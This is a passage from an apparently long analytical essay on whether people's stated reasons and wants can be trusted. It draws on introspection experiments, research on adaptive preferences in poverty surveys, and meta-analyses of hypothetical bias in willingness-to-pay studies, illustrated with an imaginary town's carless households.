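Nisbett and Wilson found the same problem in a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, but the cords were too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that the hint had helped. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited that hint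 and denied that the real one had played any part. A follow-up question can therefore draw out an unstated reason, but it can also lead someone to accept a false one.

### Comparing reports with outsiders' guesses

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested whether people know more about their reasons than a stranger could guess. Participants read a file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The files varied in five details, including whether she was attractive, had excellent academic results or spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants gave her several ratings and said how much each detail had affected each one. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

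| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The participants' reports closely matched the outsiders' guesses, whether or not the reports were correct. Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups applied the same general theories, which happen to be accurate for judgements of intelligence. They propose that a correct report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

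This test is sensible, but the experiment was a crude version of it. Each correlation covers only five details and compares group averages, which would not show whether a particular participant really did dislike the applicant for spilling the coffee and said so.

Nisbett and Wilson say that they mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Still, studies chosen this way can show that people are sometimes badly wrong about their reasons, but not how often this happens in ordinary life.

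*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to sceptics about introspection, argues that the proper object of introspection is the process of deciding, and that sceptics have looked instead at what caused that process. On this view, a shopper might accurately report comparing the stockings and settling on the last pair without knowing why that pair seemed best. This may defend introspection, but it doesn't help the interviewer in the imaginary town, who is asking about causes. A household can describe accurately how it decided and still be wrong about whether money was the reason.

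### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. People didn't notice most of the swaps, and went on to explain why they had picked a face they had turned down. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

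These explanations cannot have been accurate, because the person had not chosen that face. This makes the result harder to explain away than the one with the stockings. However, little depended on the choice, and some people may have liked both faces about equally. It would be much harder to persuade a household that it had bought a car. But if an interviewer misread last year's form and asked, "You told us you didn't want a car. Why is that?", some households might defend an answer they never gave.

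### How well people know what mattered to them

Recent evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of the kitchen and the amount of traffic nearby. In the simplest model of such a choice, a person gives each home a value

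V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

and picks the home with the higher V. Each a is the home's score on an attribute, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute, from −1 to 1.

For example, a large home on a busy road might score 0.9 for size and 0.7 for traffic, and a smaller one on a quiet road 0.5 and 0.1. Someone who weights size at 0.8 and traffic at −0.4 values the large home at 0.44 and the small one at 0.36, so they pick the large one. Someone with weights of 0.4 and −0.8 values them at −0.20 and 0.12, so they pick the small one. Over 100 such choices, the weights that best explain a person's decisions become fairly clear.

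Many people don't do the full calculation. Some look at a single attribute, some count several attributes equally, and some note only which home is better on each. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of these shortcuts and found that only 40% of participants used the full calculation. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone used it, which probably made people look less aware of their choices than they were.

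After choosing, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them and said which shortcuts they had used. The researchers compared these reports with the choices. They also ran a version with real films, in which participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

| Measure | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
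| Average correlation between reported and actual weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who described their method entirely correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Someone guessing would have described the method correctly about 17% of the time. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, puts the usual correlation between reported and revealed weights in earlier research at 0.40 to 0.70. The result for films is therefore typical, and the results for homes are unusually high. They were also higher than most decision scientists expected. Of 147 who predicted the correlation for homes, only three guessed as high as 0.80, and the average guess was 0.44.

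Morris and colleagues also applied the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid the observer for working out that person's weights. The participants received no such payment, yet their correlations were higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation, though they accept that participants might have relied on other things they knew about themselves, such as memories of earlier choices. Which explanation is true matters little to a researcher who only wants to know what people care about.

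These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, showed them every attribute and asked only about those attributes. Someone could know that size mattered most and still lean slightly towards whichever home was on the right.

The results also come from rating scales. Participants first described in their own words how they had chosen, but the published analysis does not use those descriptions. So the experiments show that people can report how much weight they gave each factor when a researcher lists the factors, but not that they would mention the right factors unprompted.

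### Blaming an obstacle

In each of those choices, the participant could pick either home, so the experiments tested how well people report their wants, not their limits. The experiments with stockings, word pairs and faces did not test reports of limits either.

Someone who says "The bank refused us, so we have no car" makes two claims. The first is that the bank refused. People should usually get this right, and the bank's files can confirm it. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a great deal about their own history, attention and plans that no observer does. The second claim is that the household would have a car if the bank had agreed. This is a causal claim, open to the same doubts as a shopper's reason for choosing a pair of stockings. A household may remember the refusal correctly and still be wrong about the car, perhaps because it would have lost interest after seeing the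 price of petrol.

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report a cause correctly when it is easy to recall, plausible, and has few plausible rivals. A refused loan is memorable and plausible, but other limits are easier to miss. People tend to overlook things that did not happen, so a worker may not mention a job that nobody told her about. People also expect a large effect to have a large cause. In one study, people with insomnia blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked smaller causes, such as an overheated room. Similarly, a household might say it has gone ten years without a car on principle, when it actually gave up on getting one because of a tedious form.

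People can also blame an obstacle that made no difference. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 90 students watched a short documentary. Some heard a power saw in the hall, others saw the film out of focus, and the rest had no distraction. Neither distraction had a detectable effect on how the students rated the film. The experimenter then apologised for the conditions and asked whether they had affected the ratings. Of those who had heard the saw, 55% said it had lowered at least one rating, and 27% of those with the blurred picture blamed the focus. The apology may have encouraged these answers, and the saw could have put off a few students without moving the average. Still, of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether people use an outside obstacle as an excuse, and many of the students apparently did.

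But people also deny real outside influences. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. However the researchers put the question, their participants insisted that the other people had made no difference. An outside cause is therefore easy to report only if it seems like a reasonable explanation, and perhaps a respectable one.

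Respectability matters because people may hide a reason from themselves as well as from the interviewer. *Self-Knowledge* (Wilson and Dunn, 2004) describes motives to hide things from oneself as the most often cited explanation for people's lack of self-knowledge. Someone who dislikes exercise may sincerely believe they have no time for it. If so, promising them anonymity would not change their answer, because they are not lying.

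A direct test would need to control the limit. A researcher could privately find out whether each participant prefers a mug or a pen as a prize, then tell a random half that the pens have run out. Everyone in that half would take a mug, and the researcher would ask each of them why. The shortage limited those who preferred the pen, but those who preferred the mug would have taken it anyway. The share of each group that blames the shortage gives the two percentages for the speaker model. If many of the people who preferred the mug blamed the shortage, researchers would have reason to lower their estimates of how many people are limited, as with the 27 answers in the imaginary town. People may make excuses about mugs less often than about money, however.

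### Reasons for spending a windfall

Economists already ask thousands of people at a time for their reasons. Between November 2022 and January 2023, Colarieti, Mei and Stantcheva surveyed 2,923 Americans aged 25 to 65 who were working or looking for work (*Heterogeneous Spending and Saving Behaviors*). They asked people how their households would respond to an unexpected gain or loss of income. In one version, the household would receive about a tenth of its annual income, for example $4,500.

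Respondents to the survey went through 13 possible uses of the money, such as paying late bills or buying something they liked, and could then describe any other action in their own words. Next, they rated how relevant various reasons were. Some of the reasons for spending were wants ("We would like to splurge on something nice") and others were limits ("We really need some items that we cannot otherwise afford"). Because respondents rated every reason instead of choosing one, they could report both a want and a limit.

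Colarieti and colleagues used the answers to identify three types of household. *Smoothers*, 24% of the sample, keep their spending steady through gains and losses and have enough savings to do so. *Behavioural* households, 21%, follow rules of thumb or would rather not spend time thinking about a gain or loss. *Constrained* households, 6%, have too little saved, cannot easily borrow and would have to cut back on essentials after a loss. At least 49% fit none of these types.

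The 6% figure uses a strict definition of a limited household. In the same survey, 29% of households live hand to mouth, with very little money they can get at quickly, so the share counted as limited depends on the kind of limit. A large survey of household finances gives a similar hand-to-mouth figure, 31%. The first survey's figures may be too low for the country as a whole, because its respondents came from an online marketplace for surveys, and Stantcheva warns in her guide that online samples are poor at reaching people with very low incomes.

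Colarieti and colleagues also compared people's reports of how they used the American government's pandemic payments with estimates from bank accounts. The figures are in cents per dollar received and cover the first two weeks.

| Use of the payment | Survey | Bank accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, first payment | 51 | 46 |
| Debt repayment, first payment | 30 | 10 |
| Spending, second payment | 49 | 39 |
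| Debt repayment, second payment | 29 | 14 |

Reported spending is fairly close to the bank data, although other studies of bank accounts put spending from the first payment at 25 to 51 cents per dollar. Reported debt repayment is two to three times the amount in the bank data. People may exaggerate how much debt they repaid because it sounds responsible, or the bank data may miss some repayments. The comparison checks people's reports of what they did with the money, not their reasons.

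Even so, what people say about their circumstances can correct a wrong conclusion drawn from their spending. Households that said they did not have enough for basic needs expected to spend about six cents less of each windfall dollar over a year than otherwise similar households, and to put about ten cents more towards debt. Someone who saw only the lower spending might conclude that these households already had most of what they wanted.

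The economists Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland went further towards free explanation by using a language model to interview people about why they do not own shares. An AI interviewer can ask every respondent follow-up questions, which would take trained interviewers a great many hours. Follow-ups are useful because a common answer such as "I wouldn't know where to start" could describe a limit or be a polite way of saying the person isn't interested. An interviewer might ask what the person would do if a friend set up the account for them.

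But an AI interviewer can also plant a reason, as Maier did with the twirling weight. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning each respondent to one of two interviewers, one that asks only "Can you say more about that?" and one that names possible obstacles. If many more people report an obstacle to the second interviewer, some had forgotten it and others were probably accepting a suggestion. When the obstacle is money, bank records could help tell the two groups apart, although someone with $20,000 in the bank who says they have nothing to invest may have promised all of it to a builder.

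## When limits change what people say they want

Suppose a household in the imaginary town has never been able to get a car, and it sincerely tells an interviewer that it doesn't want one. If a bank offered it a car loan tomorrow, it would say no. But if it had always been able to borrow, it would have bought a car years ago and would still be driving one.

A speaker model can't correct for this, because it accounts only for differences between what people want and what they say. This household says exactly what it wants, but the limit has changed what it wants, producing an adaptive preference.

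### The fox and the grapes

The best-known account is the political theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asks why a society should judge its arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants if the arrangements shape those wants. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But Elster points out that the fox thinks so because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion hardly justifies keeping them from him.

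On this account, people neither choose the change nor notice it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes it as a non-conscious reaction to cognitive dissonance, here the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. According to Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), Elster adds that people usually come to think less of what they can't have, rather than more of what they can, and that they tend to go further than they need to. A household that can't have a car might come to despise cars when it only needed to stop minding.

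Some experimental evidence suggests that limits can change what people say they want. Pedersen (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, reports six experiments by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, with 1,304 participants. The experimenters randomly gave people good or poor feedback, usually on a practice round of a cognitive test. Those who got poor feedback dismissed the value of future goals. Because the feedback was random, it probably caused the difference. However, one bad score is much milder than a lifetime of going without something, and some participants may have played down a goal to save face while still wanting it just as much.

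### Four reasons for the same answer

Sour grapes is only one explanation for a household that could not have a car and now says it doesn't want one.

| What happened | Is "we don't want one" true? | Does the household know why it says so? | Likely response if a loan becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sour grapes: it stopped wanting a car without noticing | Yes | No | Refuses at first, but may become interested later |
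| Deliberate acceptance: it decided to stop wanting one | Yes | Yes | May reconsider the decision |
| Learning: it borrowed a car for a summer and disliked it | Yes | Usually | Refuses |
| Concealment: it wants a car but is embarrassed to say so | No | Yes | Applies |

Elster calls deliberate acceptance *character planning*, in which people know their limits and shape their wants to fit them. His chapter on sour grapes quotes S.-C. Kolm, who observes that the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if it did not depend on an illusion about the grapes. A Buddhist would question the desire without misrepresenting the grapes.

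Sour grapes is hard to distinguish from character planning. Colburn finds three ways to distinguish them in Elster and rejects them all. Elster calls sour grapes a "purely causal process", but character planning has causes too. He also says that sour grapes happens "behind the back" of the person, but so do most changes in what people want, including getting hungry. Finally, he suggests that in character planning, people's wants about their own wants shape what they want. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman described a wife who wishes she had only obedient desires, and who unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. She fits this description of character planning, but hardly anyone would call her free.

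Colburn proposes instead that adaptive preferences involve *covert influence*, meaning that they have an explanation the person cannot be aware of. The fox could not go on calling the grapes sour if he realised that he did so only because they were out of reach. Character planners, by contrast, can know exactly how they changed their preferences and still keep them.

An interviewer could therefore ask, "Do you think you'd feel the same if you had always been able to get a car?" A household that stopped wanting a car without noticing might start to doubt its answer, while one that deliberately gave up the want would already know about the change. But as the research on reasons showed, people sometimes accept a false explanation when an interviewer suggests one, so a household that never wanted a car might start to doubt its answer too.

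Beliefs may offer a better clue because other people can check them, just as someone else could taste the grapes and find the fox mistaken. If a household says that a car costs £600 a month to run, but similar cars in the same street cost £250, its lack of interest in having one may be based on that error. A correct estimate would not prove that its wants had never adapted to its limits, since people can lose interest in something without misjudging it.

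An adapted want can still be rational. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many wants other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who grew up far from the sea and loves hillwalking has no reason to regret not having sailed.

### Three wants in one household

Let v be what a car would be worth to a household, in pounds a month after all its costs, if the household had never faced a limit. Let a(t) be how much that value has fallen after t years under the limit. The present want is

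w(t) = v − a(t)

and a truthful household says it wants a car if w(t) is above zero. Suppose v is £50 and the household loses £10 of interest each year, up to a maximum of £60. After three years, a car is worth £20 to it and it says yes. After six years, a car is worth −£10 and it says no. A neighbour that could always have had a car, but for which v is −£10, also says no. Both are telling the truth.

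An interviewer could therefore measure w(t) perfectly and still not know v, because a low v with no adaptation gives the same answer as a high v with a lot of adaptation. This is the same problem as with the 60 households, except that the measured want now includes the effect of the limit.

The ownership formula ruled out this case by assuming that wants and limits were independent. Suppose 30 of the 60 households would have wanted a car if they had always been able to have one, but ten of those 30 have lost interest. Even if every household answered honestly, interviews would find only 20 that want a car. Checking a lender's files would not reveal the other ten, because households that don't want a car don't apply for car loans.

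If the limit goes away, interest may come back, though perhaps not all of it, because someone who couldn't learn to drive at 20 may not feel like starting at 60. If the household that lost £60 of interest regains £40 over several years, it ends up valuing a car at £30 a month. The interviewer could be asking about the household's interest before the loss, after the loss, or after this partial recovery.

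| Want | Value in the example | Who might need to know it |
|---|---|---|
| The present want | −£10 | A lender predicting next month's applications |
| The want after the limit has been gone for some years | £30 | A council planning roads for the next decade |
| The want the household would have formed without the limit | £50 | Somebody judging what the limit has cost the household |

The question "Would you change this if you could?" is meant to find out what a household wants now. Describing all the options doesn't reveal how those wants might change, because the household still judges the imagined options by its current wants. To try to learn what it would want after living with a car, an interviewer could ask, "If you'd had a car for five years, do you think you would keep it?" The household then has to predict how its tastes would change, which is harder than saying what they are.

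To report the third want, a household has to imagine a different past. If it could always borrow, it might have moved to a village, taken other jobs and made other friends, and the question does not specify which of these to imagine. *Three analyses of sour grapes* compares three formal models of adaptation and connects adaptation with a more general difficulty in relating decisions people make in different situations. It's also doubtful whether the third want should be called the real one. Having plenty would have shaped the wants of a family that always had three cars, and everybody forms their wants under some limits.

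Under the formula, a yes from somebody who has gone without for a long time is stronger evidence than a no, provided that limits only ever reduce wants. In that case a(t) is never negative, so a household that says yes after years without a car must have a v above zero and would have wanted one without the limit too. A no shows only that v is no greater than a(t). The exception is what Elster calls *counteradaptive preferences*, in which people want a thing more because they can't have it. Then a(t) is negative, and the limit may have produced the yes.

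### Contentment under deprivation

Amartya Sen applied a similar argument to people who have been poor all their lives. *Subjective Well-being and the Measurement of Poverty* (Kelly, 2014) quotes his observation that people in long-standing deprivation try to take pleasure in "small mercies" and cut their desires down to what seems realistic, rather than grieve all the time. Measures of satisfaction may then miss their hardship, even when they cannot get enough to eat or a basic education. Sen concluded that one should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, which he called the *capability approach*.

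Kelly reports that about half of the people Halleröd classified as poor in his 1992 Swedish data were satisfied or very satisfied with their material living standards. Sen's argument would explain this, but so would mistakes in the classification, which depended on a list of possessions and activities. Some of those people may also have cared about other things.

In 1999, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum suggested another reason people might give the same answer. People from groups long shut out of education, or of jobs outside the home, may be slow to want these things because they don't know what being educated or having such a job is like. The fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but somebody who has never met an educated woman may never have wanted an education, and so has no disappointment to escape. Information or an example might then quickly change this person's answer,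 whereas the fox already knew about the grapes.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, acknowledges that her list of central human capabilities includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves and that some still do not pursue. She partly avoids the charge of paternalism by making the option the political goal and leaving people free to decline it. This is also a practical way to act without knowing what somebody wants. If a girls' school opens, a family that truly prefers to keep its daughter at home can still do so, though the daughter may disagree. But options cost money, and a government that can't fund them all still has to decide which ones people would value.

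Adaptation also causes some problems for the capability approach. According to Kelly, other writers have argued that people's abilities also adjust to hardship. Some women, for example, work longer hours than men to get the same pay and recognition. An observer who looked only at pay would miss the extra hours.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader argues that outsiders too readily discount what deprived people say. She holds that people living under oppression usually keep their ability to judge their own lives, and that outsiders should not treat their preferences as signs of damaged autonomy. She keeps the idea of adaptive preferences, but her test is whether a preference conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, and she wants outsiders to work that out together with the people concerned.

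A woman who eats last and least in her household may believe that she deserves less food. Or she may know very well that she is hungry, but have decided that a fight with her husband would be worse than going without the food. In the second case she wants food as much as ever and is choosing the least bad of her options. An outsider who calls this an adaptive preference has mistaken a limit for a want, much as the robot did with the apples on the upper branches. The obvious way to avoid this mistake is to ask her why she eats last and take her answer seriously.

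Sen's argument and Khader's can be combined, because Sen's applies best to summary answers, such as how satisfied someone is with life, which don't show how the person arrived at them. The woman tells us much more when she explains who eats when, including who stands in her way. She may still leave out influences she is unaware of, so her explanation is strong evidence about limits she has noticed but weaker evidence about those that shaped her before she could notice them.

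Discounting what people say can also go so far that asking becomes pointless. If an aid worker takes every "yes, I want that" at face value and treats every "no" as adaptation to limits, they will conclude that the person wants it whatever the answer. To learn anything from a no, the aid worker has to accept that some of the people who say no would say it even without those limits, and needs evidence of roughly how many.

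### Testing for adaptation in deprivation surveys

Halleröd looked for that evidence in the answers to the "can't afford" question. His 2006 article, also called *Sour Grapes*, used Statistics Sweden's Survey of Living Conditions from 1998. As Kelly recounts, he assumed that adaptation takes a long time and made several predictions from this. Older people and people who have been poor for a long time should say "don't want" more often, because they have had longer to get used to going without. When people's circumstances improve, their expectations may rise, so that they say "can't afford" about things they would once have said they didn't want.

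The first two predictions were broadly right. People with limited economic resources were more likely to say they did not want an item. "Don't want" answers became more common with age, and older people with few resources tended to give them in place of "can't afford". Long-term hardship was also associated with adaptation, but less strongly than Halleröd had expected. He concluded that the question may underestimate how many people are deprived.

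The age result is the less convincing of the two because a survey from one year can't separate growing older from belonging to an older generation. The weak result for long-term hardship matters because it is closer to what the theory predicts. Adaptation may be modest, or the survey may have poorly measured how long people had been short of money.

In *The Impact of Adaptive Preferences on Subjective Indicators*, Crettaz and Suter (2013) counted how many years between 2006 and 2010 each person had spent below the European Union's poverty line. They used the Swiss Household Panel, which interviews the same people every year. They then compared people's answers in 2010, adjusting for current income, education, age, sex, employment and household make-up.

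| Answer in 2010 | Change with each extra year in poverty |
|---|---|
| Odds of blaming money for three or more missing items, given the total number missing | −12.8% |
| Odds of missing more items, whatever the reason | −0.6% |
| Income that people thought they needed to make ends meet | −5.4% |
| Odds of being more satisfied with household income | +9.3% |
| Odds of being more satisfied with life in general | +0.2% |

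The first row, which is the most relevant, shows that among otherwise similar people who lacked the same number of things, those who had been poor for longer were less likely to say that money was the reason. Over five years, the odds fall by about half (0.872⁵ ≈ 0.50). If half of the people who had never been poor blamed money, about a third of those who had been poor for all five years would.

That five-year figure is based on roughly two dozen people, since the models included about 1,300 respondents and only 1.8% of respondents had been poor in all five years. Crettaz and Suter also report that all the effects on deprivation were statistically significant, even the 0.6% in the second row. An effect that small should be impossible to distinguish from chance in a sample of about 1,300. Something may be wrong with the significance tests, so it is unclear how precise the 12.8% is.

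The pattern has other explanations. People who care little about possessions may accept low-paid work for years, in which case they wanted little before they were poor. Others may have low incomes but substantial savings, and could truthfully say that they can afford what they lack. A stronger test would be to follow the same people and check whether their answers change the longer they stay poor.

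Crettaz and Suter also calculated Halleröd's index, which weights each item by how many people call it necessary. The index rose slightly with each year in poverty, whereas an unweighted measure based on the same items fell. They suggest that people find it harder to get used to lacking something that nearly everyone considers essential. If so, it is safer to believe people when they say they don't want heating than when they say they don't want a dishwasher.

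Researchers disagree about how worried to be. Pomati (2019), in *The Consensual Approach*, describes the evidence of bias as very limited and cites both Halleröd and Crettaz and Suter in support. This is an odd reading, because both studies found adaptation in people's answers. A 2017 European study he did with Anne-Catherine Guio and others supports him better. It found that income explained why people said "can't afford" much better than it explained why they gave other reasons for lacking an item. If poor people routinely turned "can't afford" into "don't want", a low income should also have predicted the other reasons well. But income at the time of a survey is only a rough guide to how long somebody has been poor, so the study could have missed slow adaptation.

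Kelly sees a contradiction between Crettaz and Suter's findings and those of Hick, who found that asking people why they lacked something improved a deprivation index. Both could be right if the question separates poor people from others overall but works less well for those who have been poor longest. In Hick's data, only half of the people in the poorest fifth said they lacked something because they could not afford it, so Kelly wonders whether poorer people are more prone to adaptation at any age.

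Kelly's own research points the same way. She analysed a large survey and interviews with 51 people from low-income families in Northern Ireland. People mostly compared themselves with others in a similar or worse position, and lowered their expectations accordingly. Kelly still concluded that "can't afford" was the most effective measure for identifying people at risk of deprivation. She considered general life satisfaction much more vulnerable, because people based it largely on their personal relationships. Crettaz and Suter had called life satisfaction robust because it did not change with years in poverty. But a measure that barely responds to poverty would look stable whether or not people had adapted.

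### Comparing pasts, asking again and asking about children

Researchers can estimate a(t) if they find two groups of people who differ only in the limits they used to face. Suppose that until last year a lender served only the households north of the river, and everyone can now borrow on the same terms. If the two sides would otherwise have valued cars equally on average, then

average w in the north − average w in the south = average a(t)

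The comparison gives an average, so it can correct an estimate for the whole town but can't identify which southern households have adapted. It also fails if keen drivers had already moved north to get a loan. The Swiss study makes a similar comparison, but nothing like the river determined who stayed poor, so its estimate may include differences that existed from the start. *One man's rags are another man's riches* (Burchardt, 2005) used panel data to identify adaptation.

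Another remedy is to let people try the thing and then ask again. This is meant to measure the second want in the table, the one a household has after the limit has been gone for a while. If the answer changes, the experience may have created a new taste instead of reviving an old one. A researcher could separate the two by lending cars for a year to a random selection of carless households, including some that could always have had a car and some that could not. A similar rise in interest in both groups would suggest a new taste. A larger rise among those who had faced the limit would suggest that they were recovering an old one. The British answers about home internet show how much "don't want" answers can change, but the internet improved so much between the surveys that they are poor evidence of recovery.

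The third remedy is to ask people what they would want for their children. Someone who gave up on school long ago may find it easier to say that a daughter should go. The closest evidence comes from a 2016–17 survey in Uganda, which Pomati describes. Respondents were asked which things are essential for children and which ones children go without because their families can't afford them.

| Item for a child | Lacking because the family can't afford it | People who call it essential |
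|---|---|---|
| Own bed | 74% | 81% |
| Two pairs of properly fitting shoes | 71% | 79% |
| Own blanket | 66% | 85% |
| Three meals a day | 48% | 96% |

Most children had no bed of their own, yet most people considered one essential. If both percentages described the same families, at least 55% of families would lack the bed and call it essential, since 74 + 81 − 100 = 55. So the widespread lack of beds had clearly not persuaded people that children can do without them. However, items had to pass several tests to be on the list, one of which was that most people wanted them, so anything parents had stopped hoping for would have been dropped before it could be counted.

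The survey also did not compare what parents wanted for their children with what they wanted for themselves, which would reveal adaptation. Researchers might similarly compare what people want for themselves with what they think everybody should be able to afford. *Vad alla bör ha råd med*, a Swedish study of the survey that Halleröd used, found fairly high agreement on 12 necessities. If someone says a yearly holiday is necessary for everyone but says they don't want one, it would be worth asking them a follow-up question.

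Even a clear gap between the two answers could have more than one explanation. A woman of 55 who wants schooling for her daughter but not for herself may have adapted her wants to her limits. She may also want it only for her daughter because her daughter has forty more years to use it.

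## Gaps between what people say they want and what they choose

Economists can test some statements about what people would pay. For example, they ask one group what they would pay for a box of strawberries and sell the same strawberries to another group. People usually name a higher sum than buyers pay, and economists call the difference *hypothetical bias*. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) traces interest in this bias to the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, after which lawyers had to put a cost on cleaning up the oil and protecting Alaska's wildlife. Researchers had already compared stated and real payments for hunting permits in the 1970s, but the sums at stake after the spill were far larger, and a clean coast has no market price.

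The usual measure of the bias is a ratio:

ratio = average amount people say they would pay / average amount people pay

A ratio of 1 means that the two agree, and a ratio of 2 means that people say twice what they pay.

### From a fifth too much to three times as much

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) and *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) both combined studies of many kinds of goods. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) was written to help health economists but drew on evidence from every sector. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) covered only things that people buy for themselves.

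| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Ratio of stated to real payments |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 comparisons from 28 studies | Median 1.35, mean 2.60 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies | Nearly 2 on average |
| Kanya and colleagues | 84 comparisons of average payments | Mean 3.2 |
| Kanya and colleagues, weighted by precision | 54 of those comparisons | 1.79 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 comparisons from 77 studies | 1.21 on average |

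A few extreme results explain much of the disagreement. The ratios that Murphy and colleagues collected run from 0.76, where people paid more than they had said, to 25.08. Without the highest ratio, the mean would fall from 2.60 to about 2.33, while the median would hardly move. Weighting by precision has a similar effect, because it gives less influence to small studies with erratic results. Deleting extreme results also lowers the average, but it leaves the analyst to decide what counts as extreme. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which draws on 462 observations from 87 studies, criticises some earlier analysts for doing this.

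The ratio also depends on the type of good. In Kanya and colleagues' data the mean ratio was 5.99 for the environment, 1.75 for health and 2.27 for everything else, so the overall figure of 3.2 is a poor guide to health surveys. The largest ratio came from a study of protecting rainforest. Men said they would give $72.22 on average but gave $6.14, and women said $27.97 but gave $3.23. Most people know roughly what sunglasses cost, but they have no such figure in mind for a rainforest, and they can name a generous amount without having to pay it. For goods outside health and the environment, the weighted ratio was 1.25, close to Schmidt and Bijmolt's 1.21 for consumer goods, so the two analyses disagree much less than their headline figures suggest.

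Some of the measured gap comes from using different methods to measure the stated and the real payment. Murphy and colleagues accepted a comparison only if researchers had used the same method for both. About a quarter of the comparisons that Kanya and colleagues reviewed used different methods, and about nine in ten of those in health did. For example, a researcher might bargain upwards in the survey to find the highest price a person would pay, then offer the product at one fixed price in the sale. The ratio for health therefore includes any effect of the bargaining.

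Larger sums seem to bring larger gaps. Murphy and colleagues fitted this formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm and both amounts are in dollars:

ln(paid) = 0.199 + 0.498 × ln(stated) + 0.046 × [ln(stated)]²

Murphy and colleagues' formula predicts that people who state $7.18 will pay $3.89 (a ratio of 1.84) and that people who state $26.55 will pay $10.24 (a ratio of 2.59). They also write that a stated $10 needs almost no correction, but their formula reduces it to about $4.90, so the remark must come from a different calculation or be a mistake.

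Schmidt and Bijmolt also found a larger bias for more valuable products. They had predicted this because a budget doesn't restrict what people say in a survey, so people may name sums they couldn't afford. Someone who says they would pay £2,000 for a bicycle may want it that much and not have £2,000. Economists define willingness to pay as what a person would actually hand over, so they rightly call the answer an overstatement, but it may accurately report what the person wants. The finding fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because people also tend to know less about expensive things that they rarely buy.

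The meta-analyses contradict each other about the best way to ask. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price, and Penn and Hu found the same for *choice experiments*, surveys in which people repeatedly pick one of several described options. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that methods of this kind overstated real payments by about ten percentage points more than direct questions did. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that no theory of hypothetical bias specifies which factors an analysis should include, and that their results change depending on which are included.

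Even the "real" payments mostly come from experiments. In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) sorted tests of choice experiments by how realistic the comparison behaviour was. In 39 cases, the comparison was another experiment with some real consequences, such as a driving simulator that charged real tolls. Researchers observed people going about their lives in only seven cases. Wuyang Hu, who carried out one of the meta-analyses with Jerrod Penn, told Crane that the twofold gap might be an underestimate for this reason.

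People also sometimes understate how much they value something. Haghani and colleagues define the bias without assuming a direction, and quote transport researchers who report that most surveys yield substantially lower values for saved travel time than travellers' actual choices imply. Halving every stated figure would make those answers less accurate.

### Forty households that said they wanted a car

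Suppose 40 of the 60 carless households in the imaginary town tell an interviewer they want a car and mean to get one within a year. A year later, ten have bought one. The other 30 have not, for the following reasons.

| What happened | Households | Did they want a car when they said so? |
|---|---|---|
| A lender refused them | 18 | Yes |
| They spent the deposit on a holiday and regretted it | 5 | Yes |
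| They had not thought about parking, and lost interest when they did | 4 | They wanted the car they had imagined |
| They said yes carelessly, or to please the interviewer | 3 | No |

An observer with only the survey and the purchase records sees 30 broken promises. The statement was wrong in three of them and right in 18. In those 18, anyone who inferred wants from purchases would get them wrong.

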